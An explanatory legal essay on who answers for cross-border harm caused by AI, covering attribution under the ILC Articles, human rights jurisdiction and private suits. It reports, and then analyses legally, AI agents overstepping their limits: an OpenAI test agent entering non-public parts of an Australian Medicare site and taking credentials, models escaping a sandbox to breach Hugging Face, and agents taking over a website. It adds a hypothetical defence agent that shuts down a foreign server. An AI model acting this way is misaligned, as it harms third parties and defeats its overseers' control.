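# Who answers for cross-border harm caused by AI systems: state responsibility, human rights law and private liability

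## How AI causes harm across borders, and who might answer for it

Cross-border harm from AI is injury, loss or damage that people or institutions in one country suffer because of an AI system that somebody built, ran or used in another. Such harm is likely because of how companies make and sell AI. A company can train a model in one country and run it in data centres in several more, and customers elsewhere can use it over the internet or build their own products on it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites, can reach a server on another continent as easily as one nearby.

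Several parties might have to answer for the harm. The developer is the company or body that builds the AI model or system. The deployer is the company, agency or person that uses it. Often the developer deploys its own system, and sometimes the deployer is part of a state, as when an army buys targeting software. The home state is where the developer or deployer is based, so there can be two home states if they are different companies. The host state is where the computers or relay equipment are located. The affected state is where the harm occurs. The AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

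Most of the international law relevant to these parties is older than modern AI. Lawyers have to work with rules from court cases about guerrilla armies, occupied towns and factory smoke, and with national laws on negligence and faulty products.

### Three legal routes

International law is mainly law between states. To hold another state responsible for harm, a state has to show that the other committed an internationally wrongful act. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, set out the two elements of such an act. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of that state's international obligations.

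Attribution is the legal step of treating someone's conduct as the conduct of a state. A state can act only through people, and the conduct of its organs, such as the army, the police or a ministry, counts as its own even when an official disobeys orders. A private company's conduct ordinarily does not count, even if the company is large or has close ties to the government. The claimant state has to prove a further link, for example that the government directed the operation. A breach occurs when the attributed conduct conflicts with an obligation the state had at the time, under a treaty or under custom (unwritten rules that states follow as law).

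A state is not responsible for damage unless both elements are present. If a private company causes a grave accident abroad and its home state has broken no obligation of its own, the affected state has no claim against the home state. The home state does, however, owe other states due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from seriously harming them. A state that is responsible must end the wrongful conduct and make good the injury.

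Injured people cannot bring that kind of claim themselves. Their government decides whether to bring it, and may prefer not to quarrel with an ally. Human rights treaties let individuals bring their own claims against a state, before bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights, but the claimant must first establish human rights jurisdiction, the link between a state and a person that must exist before the treaty protects that person against that state. (Lawyers also use "jurisdiction" for a court's power to hear a case and for a state's power to make and enforce laws.) People on a state's own territory almost always have this link. People abroad have it only in exceptional situations, and the victims of cross-border AI harm are by definition abroad. Without the link the claim fails, even if the state plainly did the act and the injury is terrible. A claimant who establishes it must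 still prove attribution and the breach of a right, such as the right to life or to privacy.

A private suit avoids the questions of attribution and human rights jurisdiction. The injured person, business or public agency sues the developer or deployer in a national court, usually for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract. The obstacles are more practical. The claimant needs a court with power over a foreign company, and that court must decide which country's law applies. The claimant must then prove that the company was at fault or its product was defective, and that this caused the injury. Even a claimant who wins may be unable to collect if the company keeps its assets in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment.

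One event can give rise to all three kinds of claim, with different outcomes. For example, a company might owe damages to a hospital it harmed, while the company's home state owes nothing to anyone.

### What "effective control" means

Lawyers use the phrase "effective control" for both attribution and human rights jurisdiction, and the meanings are easy to confuse because each refers to control over something different.

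In the law of state responsibility, "effective control" means control over conduct, which requires that the state directed the particular operation in which the wrong was done. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, set this strict test in its 1986 judgment on US support for rebels in Nicaragua. A looser test, overall control, is met when the state organises, coordinates or helps to plan a group's general activity, even if it did not direct the operation that did the harm.

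In human rights law, "effective control" usually means that a state controls territory abroad or has power over a person there, such as a prisoner. Some human rights bodies have gone further and accepted control over the source of harm, meaning that the state controls the activity that causes the harm abroad.

Control over territory and control over conduct are separate, and one does not establish the other. Suppose an army occupies a foreign town, and a local militia that takes no orders from the army kills a shopkeeper there. Because the occupying state controls the territory, it owed the shopkeeper human rights protection and may have to answer for failing to prevent the killing. It did not control the militia's conduct, so the killing itself is not attributable to it on that ground. Now suppose a government directs a gang of hackers, step by step, to shut down a hospital's computers in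 a country where it has no soldiers. That government controls the hackers' conduct but not the territory.

Discussions of AI also use "control" in an everyday sense. In *Hostile acts without intent*, a Lowy Institute essay about the Australian incident described below, the researcher Cory Alpert wrote that AI companies are "not always in control of the decisions being made". Control here means a company's technical ability to predict and restrain what its agent does. That may matter a great deal to whether the company was negligent, but it does not settle whether a state had effective control in any of the legal senses.

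### Three cases

Three cases put these rules under different kinds of strain. Case A happened in 2026. Cases B and C are hypothetical.

| | Case A: statistics site | Case B: air strike | Case C: medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | A private contractor | A model company |
| Deployer | OpenAI | An army | A health firm in a second state |
| Home state | United States | The army's own state | One for each company |
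| Host state | Wherever OpenAI ran the agent | An ally with a data centre | The model company's home state |
| Affected state | Australia | The state where the strike lands | A third state, where the patients live |

#### Case A: the Medicare statistics site

In June 2026 OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson 2026), one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI expected it to answer from published statistics. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service,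 a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme, found a way into non-public parts of the service, and kept looking for the figure there.

The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) dates the agent's entry to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, puts it at about four or five in the morning on 19 June. Both dates are right, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

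OpenAI did not notice at the time. In July, another incident led it to begin reviewing its earlier training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the entry into the Medicare site. It told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apparently did not raise the matter when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

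Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in New York on 24 September, Australian time, and called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI wrote in its own post that it had waited so it could give a full account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) takes that explanation from OpenAI's own post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In the post, published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology in person to Australian lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Kwon said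 the models had not been "directed" to do it.

News reports differ on what the agent reached. The fullest account is OpenAI's statement of 28 September, which Gibson reproduced. It says the agent ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, looked at source code and technical information about the system, and wrote files to the server, but did not access the records of individual patients or clients. Albanese said there was no evidence that individuals were affected or that the agency's network was compromised more broadly.

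Earlier and looser versions still circulate:

- OpenAI's email of 10 September, which Information Age quotes, reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The later statement lists credentials among the things it retrieved, and iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reported the same. The later version is the better one to rely on.
- A company spokesperson first described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). Acting prime minister Richard Marles spoke only of aggregated statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Both descriptions leave out the credentials and the source code.
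- Smalley and Greig wrote that the portal contained private information. Albanese described its contents as non-sensitive data on matters such as spending.
- Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything, as Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September. Three days later OpenAI itself wrote that the model had gained non-public access and that this should not have happened.

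OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It found no access to individual records at any of them, and the attempts to get past access controls at the institute failed.

The incident was one of several in 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. The same month, Anthropic, another US company, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

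Case A caused little damage but is legally difficult. According to the Lowy Institute essay, nobody suggests Washington ordered the intrusion, and OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. Australia would therefore struggle to establish attribution in a claim against the United States. A human rights claim would lack an obvious claimant, because no individual's records are known to have been exposed. A claim against OpenAI looks more natural, since the company both developed and deployed the system, and Australia is looking into whether anyone broke its law.

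#### Case B: the air strike

An army uses an AI system that sifts surveillance data and proposes targets. A private contractor in the army's own state built the system, and part of it runs in a data centre on an ally's territory. The system wrongly marks a house in a foreign country as a military post. An officer approves the target after a brief look, and the strike kills the civilians inside. The army has no troops in that country and controls none of its territory.

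Such mistakes are plausible. Alpert's essay recounts how US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in September 2026, before officials discovered that a chatbot had made up the intelligence behind the plan.

Attribution is easy here, because an army is an organ of its state. Proving a breach is harder for the affected state, since a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. The victims' families must first show that their relatives were within the foreign state's jurisdiction under human rights law, which is difficult because the relatives were never in the army's custody and did not live on ground it held. If the families instead sue the foreign state in their own courts, they are likely to face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally may not judge another state. The contractor and the ally with the data centre also contributed, but whether either must answer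 for it is a separate question.

#### Case C: the medical chatbot

A company in one state runs a general-purpose language model on computers there and sells access to it. A health firm in a second state builds a medical chatbot on the model and offers it to patients in a third. The chatbot wrongly tells several patients that they can safely combine two medicines, and the combination causes them lasting injuries.

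No government built the chatbot, ran it or told anyone to offer it, so the companies' conduct cannot be attributed to either home state. The patients' natural route is a private suit, but the two possible defendants will blame each other. The model company can argue that it sold a general tool and that the health firm chose to give medical advice with it. The health firm can reply that the error came from a model whose inner workings it could not check. The patients have to find a court that will hear their case against companies in two foreign countries, and prove which company's failure caused the bad advice.

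## When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state is not responsible for everything its companies do abroad. The International Law Commission's commentary to its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility accepts that international law could, in theory, attribute to a state the conduct of every person and company linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids doing so because people and companies often act on their own account, with no public authority behind them.

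For at least a century, the general rule has been that a state is not responsible for the conduct of private persons. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to catch and punish the criminals. Greece could therefore be responsible for its own neglect, but not for the murders themselves. The same rule applies by default to the home state of an AI company.

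### The articles that could reach an AI company

The International Court of Justice treats the Articles' central rules on attribution as customary international law, although the Articles are not a treaty. Four of these rules are relevant to when a company's conduct counts as the state's.

Article 4 covers the organs of the state, from the cabinet to a town council. An AI laboratory inside a defence ministry is an organ, and whatever it does in its official capacity is an act of the state, even if it exceeds its authority. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means their rank gave them.

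The army in Case B is also a state organ, and its use of AI makes no difference to attribution. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that when a state organ fields a system, the organ's conduct is the state's, whether a person or a machine performed the individual act. The victims' side does not have to show who controlled the contractor that built the targeting software.

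Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. The claimant does not have to prove that the state controlled the decision. Suppose a statute empowers an AI company to use its own model to refuse visa applications. The company's refusals are acts of the state, but its sales of the same model to banks are not. The category is narrow, because the law must specifically confer a public power. A law that let any company hack back at intruders in self-defence would not be enough.

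Article 8 applies to a person or group acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, writing about cyber operations by non-state actors, reads these as three separate standards, and the Commission wrote that any one is enough. Instructions may be the easiest to prove against a company, because they can be written in a contract or an email.

A state has control over conduct ("effective control" in this field) only if it directed or controlled the specific operation and the wrongful act was an integral part of that operation. An act does not count if it was only loosely connected with the operation and escaped the state's control.

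Disobedience is also more likely to prevent attribution under Article 8 than under Article 4. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions to an outsider is not responsible if the outsider carries them out unlawfully. For example, if an intelligence agency hires a company to collect published information about a foreign port and the company breaks into the port's computers instead, the break-in is generally not attributable to the state. The result is different if the agency's officers were running the intrusion themselves and the company ignored an order to leave the cranes alone. The agency then had effective control of the operation, so the damage to the cranes is attributable to the state despite the order.

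Article 11 covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own. The classic example is the 1979 occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. The militants who seized the embassy were not at first acting for Iran, but Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then approved the occupation and decreed that it would continue. The International Court of Justice treated the occupation as an act of the state from that point. Approval alone does not amount to adoption, so a government that congratulated a company on stealing a rival's chip designs would probably not have adopted the theft. It would have done so if it had announced the theft as its own operation.

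### Nicaragua v United States

The strict test of control comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called *Nicaragua v United States*. Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for killings, kidnappings and torture that it said were committed by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government.

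The US government funded the contras' military activities from 1981 to September 1984, with a limit of $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year. The Court found that US authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, the FDN. They supplied intelligence on Sandinista troop movements, as well as radar coverage, communications and supply aircraft. US advisers planned a number of operations, or at least collaborated closely on them. According to Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, the CIA chose or approved the members of the force's political leadership and general staff. He said the CIA told the force in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 to destroy them.

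Nicaragua also pointed out that new US funding had preceded every offensive, and argued that the United States must therefore have decided the timing. The Court accepted that an offensive might have had to wait for funds, but not that the United States had provided each round of funds to start a particular offensive, or had planned that offensive.

None of this made the contras' abuses attributable to the United States. Even a "preponderant or decisive" US role in financing, organising, training and supplying the force, selecting its targets and planning its operation as a whole was not enough by itself. The contras could have committed the abuses without US control. Choosing a military target, for example, does not show that anyone in Washington ordered the killing of a prisoner there. Nicaragua therefore had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which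 the abuses occurred.

In the same judgment, the Court held the United States responsible for attacks by Latin American operatives on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations. The United States was sufficiently involved because its agencies paid the operatives and its personnel took part in planning, directing and supporting the attacks.

Nicaragua could also have won by showing that the contras depended so heavily on the United States, and that the United States controlled them so fully, that they were in effect one of its organs. All their acts would then have counted as US acts, with no need to examine each operation separately. This test, later known as "complete dependence", requires the state to have actually used the control that the group's dependence gave it. The Court thought the contras had been completely dependent in the early years, but it lacked the evidence to say how far the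 United States had exploited that dependence. The contras also kept fighting after Congress cut off military aid in October 1984, which suggested that they could survive without it.

### Overall control, and why the Court rejected it

In 1999 the Appeals Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia, a UN court that tried individuals for war crimes, declined to follow *Nicaragua*. Some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, could succeed only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The Chamber held that overall control was enough to show that they were. Financing and equipping the forces did not amount to overall control. Yugoslavia also had to have taken part in planning and supervising their military operations, but it did not have to have ordered any particular operation.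 For individuals and loosely organised groups, the Chamber still required specific instructions from the state or its later approval.

The best argument for overall control is that organised groups have a chain of command, so a state that helps run a group can rely on the group's commanders to give the detailed orders. Outsiders will rarely see those orders. If victims must prove that the state directed each operation, a government can benefit from an entire campaign and avoid responsibility by staying out of the final decisions.

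The International Court of Justice returned to the question in *Bosnia v Serbia* in 2007. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, which the Court found was genocide. Serbia had given those forces considerable military and financial support, but they were not completely dependent on Serbia. The Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed that they had some real independence. There was also no proof that Serbia had instructed or directed the massacre.

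Bosnia urged the Court to use the overall control test instead, but the Court refused. The Yugoslav tribunal tried individuals, so it had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. A test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international but wrong for deciding whether a massacre was a state's act. Rikhof and Cocan (2019) observe in *Control in International Law* that control serves different purposes in different fields. The Court's main objection rested on the principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. Overall control would make a state responsible for acts too loosely connected to it.

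The strict test also has a practical argument in its favor. A state that suffers a wrongful act may take countermeasures, meaning steps against the responsible state that would otherwise be illegal. If attribution is too easy, governments could retaliate against each other over attacks that neither ordered. This seems especially dangerous for cyber operations, where first suspicions about who was behind an attack may be wrong.

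The Court also refused to apply a special attribution rule for genocide. According to a Lexology guide to investment disputes, it held that attribution rules stay the same whatever the nature of the wrongful act, unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. The ordinary rules therefore apply to AI unless states agree on special ones.

### A ladder of state involvement

Suppose an AI company shuts down the computers of a foreign hospital. The table shows whether the shutdown would be attributable to the company's home state at increasing levels of state involvement. The middle column shows the result under Article 8 as the International Court of Justice applies it.

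| What the state does | Instructions or control over conduct | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Funds the lab | No | No |
| Buys its model | No | No |
| Sets its security rules | No, unless a rule requires the shutdown | No, for the rules alone |
| Holds shares in it | No, unless the state uses its shares to bring about the shutdown | No, for the shares alone |
| Contracts it to run a cyber operation | Yes, if the contract calls for the shutdown | Yes, if the state also helps to plan and supervise the company's operations |
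| Picks the target and the moment | Yes, if the hospital is the target | Yes |

Funding alone does not meet either test, whatever the amount. Even the *Tadić* judgment required more than financing and equipping. A state that buys a model is responsible under Article 4 for what its own officials do with it, but the purchase does not turn the seller's other activities into acts of the state.

When a government sets security rules for a lab, the rules are the state's conduct, but what the lab does under them is its own conduct unless the rules require the act that causes the harm. For example, if a government ordered a lab to keep quiet about a flaw that was putting foreign hospitals at risk, the lab's silence would be attributable to the state.

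International law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, even when the owner is a state, so state ownership alone does not usually make a company's conduct the state's. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company had in effect seized property. The seizure was not attributable to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where evidence showed that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

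Investment tribunals, which hear claims by foreign investors against states, can be more flexible. According to Lexology, they often examine ownership, financing and managerial influence together. In *Bayindir v Pakistan*, the tribunal suggested that the level of control required might be different in investment cases. This flexibility could help a foreign investor harmed by a state-backed AI company, but relying on it in a dispute between states over a cyberattack would be risky.

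Under the strict test, attribution starts with the terms of the contract. If the contract requires the company to disable the hospital, the company acts on the state's instructions when it does so, but if the contract covers only gathering intelligence about the hospital's suppliers, the shutdown may fall outside those instructions. When officials pick the hospital as the target and set the time of the attack, the state has directed the specific operation, and the shutdown is the operation's purpose. This is closer to the attacks on Nicaragua's ports than to the general selection of targets for the contras.

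The tests can give different results in a case between these last two levels. Suppose an intelligence service pays for a year-long campaign against a rival country, helps to plan it and reviews its progress every month, but lets the company choose the individual targets, and the company attacks a hospital. Under the overall control test, the attack is probably attributable to the state. Under the strict test it is not, unless the claimant can prove that the state's instructions or direction covered the attack. However, *Tadić* was about armed groups, so a court might refuse to extend the overall control test to a company.

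Complete dependence does not correspond to any one rung. A large developer with private investors and thousands of customers is very unlikely to meet the test. A front company might meet it if an intelligence service set it up, provides all its money and gives it all its orders. Everything the company did in that role would then be attributable to the state, including attacks for which nobody could find an order.

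### Is there a case against the United States over the Medicare site?

In Case A, OpenAI's agent gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held, in a passage that the International Law Commission adopts, that to attribute conduct to a state, a claimant must identify with reasonable certainty both the actors and their association with the state. Identifying the actor can be hard with AI agents. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to local police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Australia can identify the actor because OpenAI has admitted what its agent did, but the association between OpenAI and the United States is missing.

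OpenAI is a private company, not a state organ under Article 4. It is not completely dependent on the US government, since it has its own investors and sells to customers around the world. Article 5 does not apply, because looking up Australian spending on skin medicines during a training exercise is not a use of US governmental authority. Under Article 8, Australia would need evidence that US officials instructed, directed or controlled the intrusion, and none has emerged. US government contracts with OpenAI for other work would make no difference.

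OpenAI's delay in telling Australia is separate conduct and could in principle be attributed differently. If a US agency had ordered the company to stay silent, the silence would be attributable to the United States. But OpenAI says it was waiting until it could give a full account, and there is no evidence of a government order.

That leaves Article 11, but no US authority is known to have adopted the intrusion. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that in November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had missed warnings. California's government is an organ of the United States under Article 4, so its lawsuit is US conduct in international law. The suit concerns a different victim, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the United States has adopted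 what OpenAI's agents did.

The known facts provide no ground for attributing OpenAI's conduct to the United States. Applying the overall control test would not change this result, because nothing suggests that any US agency helped to plan or supervise the exercise. Australia could still argue that the United States breached its own duty of due diligence, which does not depend on attributing the company's conduct to it.

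### Does the strict test let states outsource AI operations?

It seems right not to attribute the conduct in Case A to a state, since no government appears to have wanted the intrusion. The objection to the strict test is about governments that do want such acts and arrange for a company to carry them out. In *State Responsibility in Crisis*, which introduced a symposium on the subject, Allinson (2026) argues that the law grew out of disputes between two states, with identifiable actors and discrete wrongful acts, and that it fits badly with conflicts involving contractors, cyber operations and AI-supported systems. In the symposium's closing piece, *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, Friškovec (2026) reports that some contributors focused on the law's failure to deal with non-state actors, though others were more optimistic about the law as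 a whole.

AI probably makes the objection stronger. The contras' commanders had to give orders, which a witness could in principle describe. A company with capable AI agents might need only a broad objective from the government, such as weakening a rival's ports. The agents could work out the rest, so there might be no specific instruction to find.

The usual reply is that other duties fill the gap, and the two leading cases give it some support. The United States was not responsible for the contras' abuses, but the Court held it responsible for its own conduct. It had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by funding the contras, violated the ban on the use of force by arming and training them, and encouraged breaches of humanitarian law through a CIA manual that advised them to "neutralize" judges and officials. In *Bosnia v Serbia*, the Court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide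 but had breached its duty to prevent it. A state that uses an AI company at arm's length might similarly breach its duty of due diligence, or be responsible for aid or assistance if the company is working for another state.

But these duties are not a full substitute. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because the Court was not satisfied that Serbia could have averted it by fulfilling its duty. The Court would not have had to decide this if the killings themselves had been attributable to Serbia. The duty to prevent genocide also comes from a treaty that most states have joined. No comparable treaty covers AI companies that disable hospitals, so a claimant would have to rely on more general duties whose content is less certain.

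Even so, the strict test is not the main reason states escape the consequences of cyberattacks. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven operations that investigators or governments had traced to states, and found almost no legal consequences or compensation in any of them. Their examples include NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, which is an organ of the Russian state. If they were right, the attack was attributable to Russia under Article 4, without any test of control.

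Adopting overall control would therefore matter mainly where a state helps run a company's campaign but leaves the individual attacks to the company. This gap may widen as AI agents need fewer instructions. The change would not help the patients in Case C, who were injured by a commercial product with no government involvement.

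## When no human decided on the harmful act

In Case B an officer approved the strike, and that approval is an act of the state. But a state's AI system could also do harm that nobody approved. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem asks what follows if an AI model that a state uses to defend itself mounts an operation against another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Companies' agents have already done comparable things. In spring 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents.

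Suppose a military cyber command deploys an AI agent to protect its networks, with instructions not to touch anyone else's. The agent traces an intrusion to a server in a neighbouring country and shuts the server down, which stops the cranes in a port. Nobody in the command ordered this or knew about it.

### From deployment to responsibility

The usual argument for attributing the shutdown to the state has four steps:

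1. The agent is an instrument, like a missile. It is not a separate person whose conduct might be its own.
2. Someone in the cyber command decided to deploy it. The command is an organ of the state, so under Article 4 the decision is the state's act.
3. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's Articles, what an organ does in its official capacity remains the state's act even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.
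4. The shutdown came out of the deployment, so it is the state's act too.

Mexico had to answer for the officers in the *Caire* case because of the rule in Article 7. But that rule is easy to misapply to AI, because it concerns organs and people who break their instructions. If the agent is only an instrument, it can't disobey in the legal sense, any more than a missile that veers off course can. Rohit Gupta argues in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 7 covers the commander who approves a system's use, not the system. Article 7 would matter if an officer had removed the agent's limits against orders. If every officer followed orders and the agent still left its own network, Article 7 adds nothing, and the argument depends on the link between the deployment and the shutdown.

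One way to make that link is to treat the deployment itself as the wrongful act. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that the law of armed conflict places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. A commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will attack only lawful targets breaches those duties by using it. Because the commander is an organ of the state, the state is responsible even if no human chose the target.

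This works well for reckless deployments, but less well if the commander tested the system thoroughly and had good reason to trust it, because then the decision to deploy may not have been wrongful. The claimant would do better to argue that the harmful event is itself the state's act. If an army fires a missile and it lands in the wrong country, the impact is the army's act as much as the launch is. As long as an AI agent is an instrument, the shutdown of the port's server seems no different.

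### Could an AI system stop being a tool?

The legal scholar Jaemin Lee doubts that AI systems will always be instruments. According to Gupta's Verfassungsblog essay, Lee argues that they may eventually be so far beyond human control that the law would have to treat them as persons. Holding creators or owners responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled would then be problematic. On this view, state responsibility for AI depends on how the law ultimately classifies it.

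Lack of knowledge and control is a weak ground for excusing a state, because a state answers for its soldiers even when it neither knew about nor controlled their actions. Treating an AI system as a person would not necessarily excuse the state either, since soldiers are persons too.

Personhood could matter, though, depending on what kind of person the AI system became. If it resembled a soldier, its acts would be attributable to the state, and under Article 7 this would be true even when it disobeyed orders. If it resembled a private contractor, the claimant would need to prove under Article 8 that it acted on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control, and the claim could fail because nobody ordered the act. An agent that works inside a cyber command and carries out the command's functions seems much more like a soldier. Lee suggests that the words "organ" or "entity"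 could include an AI system to which a state has delegated authority.

But the International Law Commission wrote the Articles with human beings in mind. Pacholska accepts that treating a machine as a state agent would be new law, but proposes it for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework. The proposal builds on a 1949 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations very broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska also wants to be fair to commanders, who might otherwise face charges over a weapon that passed its tests and then malfunctioned. That worry seems overstated, because a finding against a state does not oblige a military court to convict anyone.

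Bérénice Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, still requires human conduct for attribution, but this can include decisions made before the harmful act. If a soldier uses image recognition as an aid while also watching the target directly, attribution rests on the soldier's conduct. The operator of an air defence system in automatic mode has very little time to abort, so the relevant conduct is the decision to switch the system on and set its limits. For a system that recommends targets, the basis for attribution depends on whether the operator can genuinely assess the recommendations. If the operator's approval is a formality, Boutin relies on the decision to adopt and deploy the system.

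Boutin sees a possible problem only with hypothetical systems that evolve beyond human control, where the link to any human conduct might be too weak. Even then, Boutin suggests that the system itself could count as acting on the state's instructions or under its control, but warns that this would mean treating machines as independent agents. Verfassungsblog's description of this position as absolving the state is therefore inaccurate.

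Boutin also argues that a state can breach its duties, and so be responsible, long before a system is used or anyone is hurt. A state that develops military AI must make sure the system can comply with the law of armed conflict, and must stop or redesign the project if it can't. A state that buys a system must test it and ask the supplier how it works, and commercial secrecy does not excuse a failure to find out. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, requires states to review whether using a new weapon would be unlawful.

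This is a good answer to Lee for weapons, because people chose, tested and released the weapon, however independently it behaves later. The answer is less complete for the cyber agent in the port example. If the command acquired the agent for peacetime network defence, the state could argue that it was never a weapon or a means of warfare, so the state had no duty to review it.

### Does the system's own act break the chain of causation?

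Boutin treats a causal link between human conduct and the breach as part of attribution. Pacholska and Gupta disagree, and the International Law Commission's commentary supports them. Under the commentary, attribution depends on legal criteria, such as a person's position in the state, and factual causation is not enough.

Causation still matters later in the claim. Some obligations are broken only if the conduct produces a certain result. A state also owes compensation only for injury that its wrongful act caused, which is why Bosnia received none from Serbia. A state might therefore accept that the deployment was its act but argue that the agent's unexpected choice was an independent cause of the damage.

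Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, would decide such disputes by asking whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system. Stuxnet, malware aimed at particular industrial control systems, spread well beyond its target. Marques counts such spread as foreseeable even if nobody intended it, because it is an inherent risk of some cyber operations. He also counts an enemy's corruption of a system's training data as foreseeable, because the technique is well known. Manipulation might break the chain of causation only if it was so sophisticated or unprecedented that nobody could reasonably have anticipated it.

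On this approach, the state's responsibility depends largely on how precisely it had to foresee the harm. Nobody in the cyber command could have predicted that the agent would stop cranes in that port on that day. But it was obvious that an agent able to disable attackers' servers might also disable a server that other people depend on. After the incidents of 2026, a government would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent exceeding its assigned limits. It would be odd to treat the agent's choice as an outside event when the command deployed the agent to make choices without waiting for a human.

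A state might also plead force majeure, which excuses conduct when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but that an overlooked design flaw could still make the state responsible. The excuse is also unavailable to a state that assumed the risk of the event, as a state arguably does when it knowingly deploys a system whose behaviour it cannot predict.

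### Does the breach require intent?

Even if the shutdown is the state's act, it is wrongful only if it breaches an obligation. The Articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence, so whether either is needed depends on the obligation.

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group. If a faulty targeting system killed members of one ethnic group and no human had that intent, the killings would not be genocide, although they might breach other rules. Other obligations can be breached without any bad intention. The International Law Commission's examples of force majeure include bad weather that diverts a state's aircraft into foreign territory, and the state would not need that excuse if only deliberate entry were wrongful.

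Van Benthem's EJIL: Talk! post discusses the obligation to respect another state's sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, recognises two ways of violating it: infringing another state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over inherently governmental functions. States still disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own in cyberspace, and van Benthem assumes that it is.

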